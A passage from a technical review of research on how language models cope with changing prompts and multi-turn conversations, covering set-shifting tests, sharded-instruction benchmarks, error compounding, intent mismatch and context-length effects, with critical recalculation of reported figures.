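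Zeng and Wang also report that in the successful sessions, models recovered to about 80% accuracy after a single error, much as people did. That figure follows largely from how they selected the sessions. To count as successful, a session with 12 swaps needed at least 10 correct answers on the trial being plotted, which is already 83%. The comparison also favours people, because 17 of the 58 human sessions were excluded for overall accuracy below 80%, while models only had to show above-chance learning just before the swaps. Larger models succeeded more often, and proprietary ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did too, but there were only 27 proprietary sessions.

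### Agents whose tools stop working

A rule can also change in a model's environment. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave models three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which worked reliably at a time. After turn 15, the working group switched from A to B without notice. After turn 40, each run split into three branches, one where B kept working, one where A worked again, and one where C worked for the first time. The table gives the share of the next 25 turns on which each model completed the task, from 16 runs per model.

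| Model | B still works | Back to A | New group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

The results from the other branches need to be compared with those from the branch where nothing changed. Gemini failed on a fifth of turns in that branch, so the switch explains only part of its 61% failure rate with group C. GPT-5.5 did well partly because it called several groups in the same turn. Only a quarter of its calls went to C, but only about half had gone to B when nothing changed, so its share of correct calls alone would exaggerate the effect of the switch.

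The losses persisted. On a branch where C kept working for another 25 turns, completion rose by only 0.02 to 0.10. Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that worked and switch after a failure. On a score that multiplies the shares of correct calls after each change, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models hardly improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently follow the changes but didn't by default.

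*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) is broader, with 20 models and 26 changes in 18 environments. Scores fell by about 36 points from the last task before a change to the first task it affected. In runs with three changes, average scores rose from 68.6 to 70.5 to 72.5 across the changes. The tasks and the changes differed each time, so the paper rightly does not interpret this rise as a sign that the models were learning to adapt.

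### Coming back to an earlier sequence

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found that a model can resume an old task in two different ways. They trained a small transformer on trajectories from several linear systems, cut into labelled segments and shuffled together. In each system, every state is a fixed rotation or reflection of the previous one, without noise. The test prompt showed ten states from each system, then repeated one system's label and continued its trajectory.

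The model has to use the label to predict the first state after it. From the second state on, it can also work out which system has resumed from the state that has just appeared. When Daniels and colleagues gave the model the wrong system's label, the first prediction followed that label, but later ones were almost unaffected. In another version, they made the state just before the second prediction the same for all systems, so only the label could identify the right one. With two systems, the error on the second prediction rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, as bad as predicting zero. The model failed to use the label for the second prediction even though it had just used it for the first.

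The two abilities also developed at different times in training, and pruning the network left two sets of connections that didn't overlap. Daniels and colleagues looked for the same split in checkpoints saved during the training of the language model OLMo-2 7B, using prompts with two examples of English-to-Spanish translation. When the labels were "X:" and "Y:", the model did worse on the first token of the translation than on the second until about 50,000 training steps. With the labels "English:" and "Spanish:", the gap disappeared. This means that with the "X:" and "Y:" labels, the model could already translate but failed to infer from the examples that it should start.

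For a test of changing prompts, this means scoring the first token of each answer separately. In a long answer, the later tokens can lower the average loss even if the model starts every answer on the wrong task. The model predicts those tokens after the tester has supplied the correct first token, which reveals the task.

### Changes inside the model

Several groups have looked for adaptation in a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "In-Context Learning of Representations"), placed 16 unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk across it. For each word $i$ they averaged the activity $h_i$ over its recent occurrences and computed

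$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. As the walk grew longer, $E$ fell, meaning that neighbouring words came to have similar representations. Accuracy at naming a valid next word began to climb steeply shortly after $E$ reached its minimum. Old associations did not vanish, however. With days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual order still dominated the representations, and the new ring showed up only in weaker components.

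Researchers dispute what this reorganisation means. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes a rival explanation, in which induction heads copy transitions from earlier in the prompt and the model never infers a grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces the main result but finds that models often can't use the new representations flexibly. Park and colleagues also never changed the grid within a prompt. They averaged activity over the last 50 tokens, and anyone who repeats the experiment with a switch should use a shorter window. Otherwise, for up to 50 tokens after the switch, the average would mix old and new activity even if the model had adapted at once.

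In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed conversations and measured how far the classifier scored true answers above false ones. This margin turned negative for questions related to the conversation. The model's accuracy on questions about its own consciousness fell from 86.4% to 36.4% after a conversation on that subject. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero after a role play in which the model came to describe itself as a god. On general science questions, accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation.

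When the model argued both sides of a debate in turn, its representations flipped back and forth with the role, so we can't conclude that it had lost the facts. A story on a similar theme, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-playing as the explanation, and the flips look more like switching between tasks than slowly overwriting one. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of the model and small in the 4-billion one. The researchers tried only a few conversations, but these are enough to show that a classifier fitted on an empty prompt can't be relied on to identify true statements later in a conversation.

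Zeng and Wang found a different gap between internal activity and behaviour. Just before each new word, a classifier could identify which of the two rules applied from the model's internal activity with about 90% accuracy, even in sessions where the model failed to reverse the whole rule. Most of those readings came well after a swap, so they don't show that the information was there in time. But training that made the internal difference between the two rules more uniform across words raised the share of successful sessions from 16.2% to 43.2%. This improvement is better evidence that the arrangement of the information matters than the classifier's accuracy alone.

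### Running the test

It is easiest to start with a source whose ideal predictor can be computed, such as two coins that land heads 75% and 25% of the time, with a 1% chance of a swap before each flip. The ideal predictor's recovery time is a realistic standard for the model. If the predictor gives the 75% coin a probability near 1 when a swap happens, it takes a surplus of about four tails, or around eight flips on average, for the other coin to become more probable, so a model that takes eight flips isn't slow. For other sources, the run-length method for sudden changes gives the corresponding standard.

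The change should come at several different points, because a single change point, as in the coin trial above, can't distinguish a fixed discount from a memory that adjusts to the prompt. If the coin switches after 10, 50 or 200 flips, a predictor that counts every flip equally needs another 10, 50 or 200 to return to even odds, while one with a discount of 0.88 needs between four and six in every case. It also helps to run the switch in both directions and swap the names of the two faces, so that a preference for "heads" cancels out.

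Each changing prompt needs two controls. One is a prompt of the same length in which nothing changes, and the other uses the new rule throughout, which shows the best the model can do under that rule. For agents, Run and Ding add that a claim of adaptation should come with a comparison of ways to manage memory. Otherwise, the agent may have succeeded only because the prompt contained instructions or the history contained a near-copy of the answer.

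Measuring the loss at every position takes little computation when the model's probabilities are available. Kossen and colleagues point out that one pass over a prompt gives a prediction for every token in it, so a single run yields the whole recovery curve. Because the tester knows the true probability of each flip, the curve can use the KL divergence from that probability instead of the loss on the observed flip, which removes much of the noise. For some commercial models the probabilities aren't available, so the tester has to estimate them from repeated answers, which takes more computation.

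A tester can also run the same test as a conversation, with one flip per message. *BayesBench* (2026) provides a template in which the model answers "Noted." to each flip and predicts at the end. The template's final message also states the total numbers of heads and tails. Those totals are enough to predict a coin that never changes, but if the coin might have switched, the order of the flips also matters, and stating the totals could lead the model to ignore it. A tester should therefore leave the totals out.

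## Measure what is lost across the turns of a conversation

Nobody can compute an ideal predictor for most real conversations, but a tester can give a model the same task both in a single message and in pieces over several turns, then use the single-message result as the standard for the other. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. A revised version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, and other groups have reused the method.

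### Splitting an instruction into pieces

One example is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then adds four more pieces, which cover his sister, the hourly rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will give three hours, and then has to discard that answer when the user mentions the melting.

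A sharded conversation splits an instruction into pieces and reveals at most one per turn. The first piece always gives the overall goal, the others can come in any order, and together they contain everything in the original instruction. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, picking whichever piece suits the conversation and rephrasing it. The model being tested gets only the background it needs, such as a list of available tools, and no warning that more information will follow.

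Another GPT-4o-mini component detects when a reply contains a full answer, and a program scores that answer. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out, and only the best attempt counts. This favours the split version, since a model can have up to five attempts at the snowball problem when it comes in pieces but only one when it comes whole. Stopping at the first correct answer also means the test can't show whether a model would have abandoned that answer later. A tester who cares about the final reply should score that too.

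Laban and colleagues compared giving a model the original instruction in one message, all its pieces as a list in one message, and the pieces over several turns. The table shows the average scores, calculated from the paper's results for each model. The first four rows are percentages correct, and the last two are quality scores out of 100.

| Task | Whole instruction | Pieces as a list | Pieces over turns |
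|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Maths problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Document summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Models kept about 95% of their original performance with the list, which has the same reworded pieces as the conversation. If the rewording had left something out or made the task much harder to understand, the list scores would have fallen as well. Most of the loss must therefore come from giving the pieces over several turns.

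Before the main experiment, Laban and colleagues discarded instructions for which the list scored less than 80% as well as the original. This was a sensible way to remove faulty rewordings, but it left only instructions for which the list worked, so the 95% does not show that splitting an instruction is harmless in general. Anyone who splits a new set of tasks needs to run the list condition again.

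### The figures of 39%, 65% and 35%

The paper's main result is an average drop of 39%. For each task, each model's score over several turns is divided by its score on the whole instruction. These ratios, averaged over tasks and then over models, come to 61%. Averaging the scores themselves gives nearly the same relative loss, from about 66 to 40, a difference of about 27 points when calculated from the unrounded scores.

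The introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%. Neither number matches an average in the results table, and the fall would be a relative loss of 28%, not 39%. The average best-case score over several turns is 65, but the corresponding score for the whole instruction is 76. The caption of the first illustration in the 2025 version gives 35%, without a calculation, and the conference version replaces it with 39%. The 39% is therefore the figure to use, as a relative loss and not as percentage points.

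Stronger models kept about the same share of their performance as weaker ones. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64% and 61%.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition. If $S$ is the set of ten scores, Laban and colleagues define aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

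Aptitude measures how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Averaged over the 15 models, aptitude fell from 76 with the whole instruction to 65 over several turns, while unreliability rose from 24 to 50. With the list, aptitude was 75 and unreliability was 26. The paper concludes that models mainly become less reliable in conversation, with only a minor loss of aptitude.

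That conclusion depends heavily on how the measures work. In the four pass-or-fail tasks, every run scores either 0 or 100. With ten runs, aptitude is 100 if at least two runs succeed, and unreliability is 100 if between two and eight succeed. If a model's chance of success on every instruction fell from 95% to 30%, its aptitude would drop only from 100 to about 86, while its unreliability would rise from about 12 to about 86. Most users would say that this model had become much worse at the task. The high aptitude does support the paper's advice to try again in a new conversation after a failure.

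Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model pick its most probable tokens more consistently, which can make it more reliable. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 18 to 3 when it got the whole instruction at once, but only from 41 to 32 over several turns. GPT-4o-mini stayed at about 50 over several turns. When the simulated user's temperature was also set to 0, unreliability was still about 30 for both models. In practice, models aren't fully deterministic at temperature 0, and Laban and colleagues point out that one different token in an early reply can change everything that follows.

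### Restating what the user has said

Laban and colleagues also tested whether reminders help. In one version, the user restated all the pieces in a final message after the model had failed. In another, each message repeated everything the user had revealed so far. The table gives average accuracy on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

| Model | Whole instruction | Pieces as a list | Pieces over turns | Restated at the end | Restated at every turn |
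|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Restating it at every turn recovered 31% and 18%. The paper reports a benefit of 15–20% for restating at every turn, which fits only GPT-4o. A final restatement works better but is harder to use, because a program managing a conversation can't identify the last message in advance.

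The same figures show that the earlier turns can do a lot of harm. GPT-4o failed in about 41% of the ordinary split conversations, and the final restatement fixed about 43% of these failures. When GPT-4o received the list in a new conversation, it failed only 9% of the time overall. Even if all of those failures were in cases that had also failed over several turns, a new conversation would have solved 78% of those cases. The final message contained the same information as the list, so something in the earlier turns was hurting performance. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether the cause was the model's own premature answers, the longer prompt or something else.

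For users, Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything they have told it and taking the result into a new conversation.

### Tasks that survive the split

Models do some tasks just as well when the instructions are spread over several turns. In a small extra experiment, Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a ten-sentence German document to translate into English, two sentences at a time. GPT-4o's translation score was 35.9 with the whole document at once and 40.9 over several turns, and GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. A new sentence leaves the earlier translation valid, unlike a new fact in the snowball problem, which changes the entire answer. Laban and colleagues suspect that performance drops most when a task has many requirements and each new one affects the whole solution.

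The number of pieces may matter too. The paper tested 31 complex instructions, each split into anything from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. The paper concludes that the number of pieces makes little difference once there is more than one. GPT-4o-mini's results fit that conclusion better. Its unreliability rose from 32 to 45 with two pieces, then stayed between 53 and 65 with more.

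### Conversations with document retrieval

Many chat systems search a collection of documents before they answer. Handa and Azad (2026) applied the same test to these systems in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*. They converted 750 questions that require several facts into conversations and ran 1.5 million simulations using ten models, both with seven retrieval methods and without retrieval. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer.

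When the search used all the user's messages so far, the average score fell from 43.6 to 38.5, a loss of 11.7%. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. Scores fell by 16.3% when the search used only the latest message, and by 17% without any retrieval.

Here, the list condition shows a different cause. The table gives how much is lost when the list replaces the original question, and how much more is lost when the pieces arrive over several turns. A negative number is a gain.

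| System, searching with all messages | Points lost to rewording | Points lost to turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven retrieval methods | 5.8 | −0.6 |
| BM25, a keyword search | 11.7 | −5.2 |
| HippoRAG, which searches a graph of entities | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| No retrieval | 2.5 | 1.5 |

On average, rewording accounts for the whole loss in the systems with retrieval. The wording of the pieces shows why. One original question asks who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the split version, the user first asks who married someone, then says that the man starred in something, and finally names the programme. A keyword search has few useful terms until the last message. Spreading the pieces over turns lets the system search several times, which can recover documents that a single search using the whole list missed.

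Even when the system had found all the supporting passages for both versions, the split version scored 11.6 points lower than the original question. That comparison leaves out the list, so the wording could again explain part of the difference.

Restating everything at the end worked very well for some systems. Handa and Azad tested this on three models, with the search using only the latest message. It recovered between 92% and 123% of the loss for the three retrieval methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords, but between 7% and 39% for the other four. The restated message is much like the list, so it helps most when rewording did little harm.

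### Results on newer models

The gap has narrowed somewhat since 2025 but remained in the newest models tested. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had rerun the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. The loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The article describes the loss as relative to accuracy on the list, whereas the original 39% is relative to accuracy on the whole instruction. Measured against the list, the original loss would be about 36%, so the improvement may be only half as large as it looks.

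*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o, on 627 instructions split across turns. It scored only the final answer, at temperature zero. The size of the loss depended on both the task and the model, and a higher score on the whole instruction did not predict a smaller loss. Of 2,989 instruction-model pairs, 977 went from right to wrong or lost at least ten points out of 100. This count leaves out pairs that improved, so it overstates the net loss.

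GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in the retrieval study too, but with retrieval it lost 5.4 points on average over several turns. Without retrieval, its score fell 7.8 points, from 42.6 to 34.8, and 5.7 of those points were due to the turns, not the rewording. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points with retrieval, although its unreliability nearly doubled.

Other tests also find losses in recent models, but their figures aren't comparable. *TurnWise* (2026) finds that GPT-5 Chat's answers in multi-turn chat are worse than its own single-turn answers. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of tool-using models, Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The paper warns against attributing the decline to the conversation alone, because the benchmark's automated judge doesn't receive the tool results from earlier requests.

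The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In *SCB* (2026), a sharded test for speech systems, GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% with the whole instruction, 81.6% with the list and 76.6% over several turns. Its score over several turns was 6.6 points higher than with the whole instruction but 5.0 points lower than with the list. All four commercial systems in the test did worse over several turns than with the list, by up to 25 points.

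Training can remove much of the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31% over several turns before training. Training recovered 75–100% of the gap, and all but the smallest kept their single-turn performance. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards models for correct answers and for declining to answer when they have too little information, and reports an improvement from 62.6% to 75.1% on the sharded tests. However, training on sharded conversations may make the sharded tests a poorer guide to how a model handles other kinds of conversation.

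### One kind of changing prompt

The simulated users are more orderly than real ones. They state their goal at the start, reveal something new at each turn, and have always provided everything the model needs by the end. Laban and colleagues argue that real conversations are messier, so the true loss is probably larger. That is plausible, but real users can also help in ways simulated ones rarely did. For example, someone who reads "three hours" may immediately point out that the model has ignored the melting.

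The models also had no warning that the user would add more. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that some information might be missing and that it could ask questions, its average accuracy on four tasks rose only from 59.1% to 60.2%. It gained about seven points on Python functions and lost six on calls to software tools. The warning was a single sentence given to an old model, so the result doesn't show how well a current model would respond to clearer instructions. The study's six tasks were all in English and had answers that a program could score, so they leave out open-ended work such as creative writing.

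The task stays the same throughout a sharded conversation, but the user reveals it gradually. After the opening question, the facts about Jay's snowballs can come in any order, and the answer is still five hours. That makes them like the exchangeable examples in the theory of fixed prompts. The best strategy is to give every fact full weight, so a model that discounts older messages may do well on tests where the rule changes and badly on this one.

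*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) extends the method to users who change their minds. The simulated users reveal their wishes gradually, revise them, and sometimes switch to a different goal. Scores fell substantially across model families, even for models that did well when given the complete task at the start. The model has to remember earlier messages and also work out which ones still apply.

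## Find out why a conversation goes wrong

Models lose about 39% of their performance on average when a user spreads an instruction over several turns, but only about 5% when the same pieces are in one message. Something about the turns must therefore cause most of the loss. The model's own replies may mislead it, it may misinterpret what the user wants, or the conversation may be too long. A tester can separate these explanations by editing a failed conversation and running it again.

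### How one error leads to another

In a conversation, a language model has written much of the text it continues, whereas people wrote most of the text it was trained on. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes this difference as covariate shift, and here the model itself causes it.

The usual name for the problem is exposure bias. *DistillLens* (2026) measures it for a small model that learns to imitate a larger one. If $p$ is the larger model's next-token distribution and $q$ the smaller one's, the extra error due to the small model's own text is

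$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim q}\,D(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\;-\;\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p}\,D(p_t\,\|\,q_t).$$

Both sums measure the mismatch between the small model and the larger one, the first on text the small model wrote and the second on text from the larger model. Both are zero if the small model copies the larger one perfectly. If the copy is imperfect, the first sum can be much larger than the second, because ordinary training lowers only the second.

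Errors can therefore accumulate quickly. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) cites a result by Ross and colleagues that the number of errors made by a learner trained only on an expert's histories can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of an error at each turn and, in the worst case, gets every turn wrong after its first error. Over 20 turns, it makes about two errors on average. If it recovered after each error, the average would be 0.2.

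A good next-token predictor may behave like this without any fault in its training. Suppose 99% of the authors in the training text get 1% of their sums wrong, and the rest get half of them wrong. The first sum in a new list then has a 1.5% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the chance for the second rises to 17%, and after two wrong sums the chance for the third is 48%. These probabilities are correct for a list by an unknown author, but when the model is writing the list for a user who wants the right totals, they make it more likely to follow one mistake with another.

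Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether real models do this. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would not reach that failure rate until turn 69.

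To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so carrying a wrong total forward did not count as a new error. With a fully correct history, any decline by turn 100 must come from length. Larger models declined less, and those with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. But even these models did worse as the history contained more errors. Because the researchers planted the errors, differences in difficulty between conversations can't explain the effect.

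The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains these models to solve the task rather than continue the text. The chat format also removes their earlier reasoning, so they may work out each turn from scratch.

Telling the other models to check earlier totals did not solve the problem. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up its context window. Keeping only the last few turns worked better, though it suits only tasks like this one, where the latest total contains everything the model needs. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% followed a similar pattern. They acknowledge that it is hard to say objectively which steps in such runs are wrong.

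### Taking the replies away

Real conversations are less repetitive than running totals, and their earlier replies can be useful. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer each user message in 350 logged conversations of five to ten rounds, with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with one based on the full history. The table shows how many models did about as well or better with less history.

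| What the model received | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The last exchange and the current message | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The current message only | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Models often did better with summaries than with the full history, and the reduced versions could match it with about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of the later user messages were self-contained requests. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier turn, and models could often act on it without seeing the reply. The remaining 33.1% referred to an earlier turn without giving concrete feedback, as in "Reflect on your response."

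The table is only indirect evidence about a model's own text, because the replies in the history came from the logs. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better with user messages only. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with the full history. DeepSeek also did slightly better with the full history when the judge saw the final answers without the reasoning.

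The clearest harm came when models reused something that no longer applied. In one conversation, a user who had received code for a method called UMAP asked for t-SNE instead, and the model kept a setting that belonged only to UMAP. An automated judge found problems of this kind in about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the flagged replies, all 96 problems in the three main categories disappeared.

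That result is weaker than it looks, because a model can hardly copy a setting from a reply it no longer sees. The flagged replies also weren't regenerated with the original history, so some of the problems might have disappeared anyway. A test on 103 sharded maths problems is better evidence, because the problems have correct answers. Removing the model's replies recovered part of the accuracy lost over several turns. In some of the recovered cases, the model had earlier invented a detail or decided that the problem was impossible, and had then stuck to it.

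In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues replayed each conversation from all six sharded tasks with the same user messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged.", and had the model write the last one again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Receiving the instruction in pieces had lowered the five models' scores by 0.137 to 0.224, so replacing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the average loss.

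The average change was small, but some tasks improved a lot and others got much worse. Scores rose by 0.223 for calls to software tools but fell by 0.133 for code, where an earlier draft is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its replies. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since Li and colleagues compared the new answers with the original ones rather than with fresh answers to the unedited conversation.

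They also checked whether the benefit came from shortening the history. In 264 conversations, a single "Acknowledged." raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original reply's length raised it by 0.068. The content of the replies therefore mattered more than their length, although length could still have an effect of up to about 0.04, given the margin of error.

Li and colleagues took conversations that had failed on a pass-or-fail task and replaced one reply at a time. In 48.4% of these conversations, replacing a single reply led to a correct answer in at least one of the attempts. This result is hard to interpret because they tried about six replies per conversation. If simply rerunning a failed conversation succeeded 10% of the time, six tries would produce at least one success in 47% of cases. The harmful replies were no more likely to be recent than old, so deleting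 the oldest ones is not a reliable fix. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) addresses how to find the turn responsible so that a system can repair the conversation from there.

### When the model misunderstands the request

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models remain able to do the task but misjudge what the user wants. Their argument starts from a formula that splits the probability of a response $R$, given the conversation $C$, over the user's possible intentions $I$:

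$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C).$$

The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a request it has understood, and the second is its ability to understand the request. Because models do well on complete instructions, Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to the second. When a request is vague, a model trained to be helpful guesses what a typical user would mean. It may then treat the next piece of the user's instructions as approval of that guess. They argue that larger models will not solve this, because better predictions about typical users still don't establish what a particular user means.

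Their remedy puts a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, and the assistant answers only that request. The mediator follows a few written rules, which another model derives by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks. Five examples per task were enough. The table shows average accuracy on the four pass-or-fail tasks, recalculated from the individual task scores.

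| Model | Whole instruction | Pieces over turns | With the mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

The large gains support the claim that the ability is intact. GPT-4o-mini scored only 54.7 with a plain summary of the conversation and 56.5 with a tool that stores facts about the user, so the content of the rewritten request clearly matters. Liu and colleagues also revealed the pieces in a logical order, which Laban and colleagues had not done. GPT-4o-mini's loss was still nearly as large as before, so a confusing order is not the main cause.

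But besides making the request clearer, the mediator removes the earlier replies from the assistant's prompt and makes the prompt much shorter. One learned rule is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the clearer request and how much from removing the replies.

The formula can't show why a conversation goes wrong either, because it assumes that the conversation affects the response only through how the model interprets the request. If an old wrong answer distracts a model that has interpreted the request correctly, the formula still counts the failure as a misunderstanding.

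There is also direct evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that the user's words leave out information the model needs. By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the user has supplied everything, and models do only slightly worse with the list, which shows that the wording was clear enough. It remains plausible that models misread a fragment because of the guess they have already made. If so, the misunderstanding and the model's own replies are parts of the same failure.

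Liu and colleagues also argue that performance falls by about 60% regardless of model size, and they take this as a sign of a shared cause. But the figure appears to be the share of performance that models kept, which averaged 61% in the original results, not the share they lost.

### Adding length and nothing else

To test the effect of length, researchers keep the task the same and add irrelevant text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put essays between the information needed for a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 97% of a set of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%.

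Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space, and when they masked the added tokens, which hides them from the model's attention but leaves the gap in the position numbers. Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost seven points on school maths, three on programming and one on general knowledge questions.

However, blank space and masking may not be neutral. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and asked for the code. The table gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy for prompts of about 32,000 tokens in the first two rows and about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in the last.

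| Text around the statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral text, visible | 96–99% |
| The same text, masked | 48–54% |
| Statements in the same format, some giving the river another code | 11–21% |

Masking is probably a problem because it creates long gaps in the positions, which did not occur in the model's training. Blank space can also be harmful. On general knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while blank space lowered it to 36.0%. So part of the effect that Du and colleagues attribute to length may come from the unusual padding.

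Rival statements do so much more damage because of how attention works. If the correct statement has a score of $s^*$ and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, its share of the attention is

$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If the correct statement scores 10 and each of a thousand neutral tokens scores 0, the correct statement gets 96% of the attention. Adding one rival that also scores 10 cuts this to 49%, because the rival takes as much attention as 22,000 neutral tokens. Across five small models, the measured share of attention explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, while length explained at most 8%.

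The result comes from models of at most three billion parameters on a simple lookup task, but it suggests how an old reply might do harm. In the snowball problem, "three hours" stays in the prompt and competes with the correct answer of five. Much of what looks like an effect of conversation length could be competition from earlier answers.

Length itself does seem to affect reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five recent reasoning models the same problems alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare, and after an unrelated problem in an earlier turn. The table shows accuracy on difficult science questions, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

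| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | After an unrelated turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 (12,927) | 89.6 (10,922) | 88.7 (3,334) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 (12,364) | 82.1 (6,939) | 83.8 (4,722) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 (3,638) | 82.6 (2,047) | 78.5 (1,353) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 (11,121) | 78.0 (7,619) | 73.2 (4,669) |
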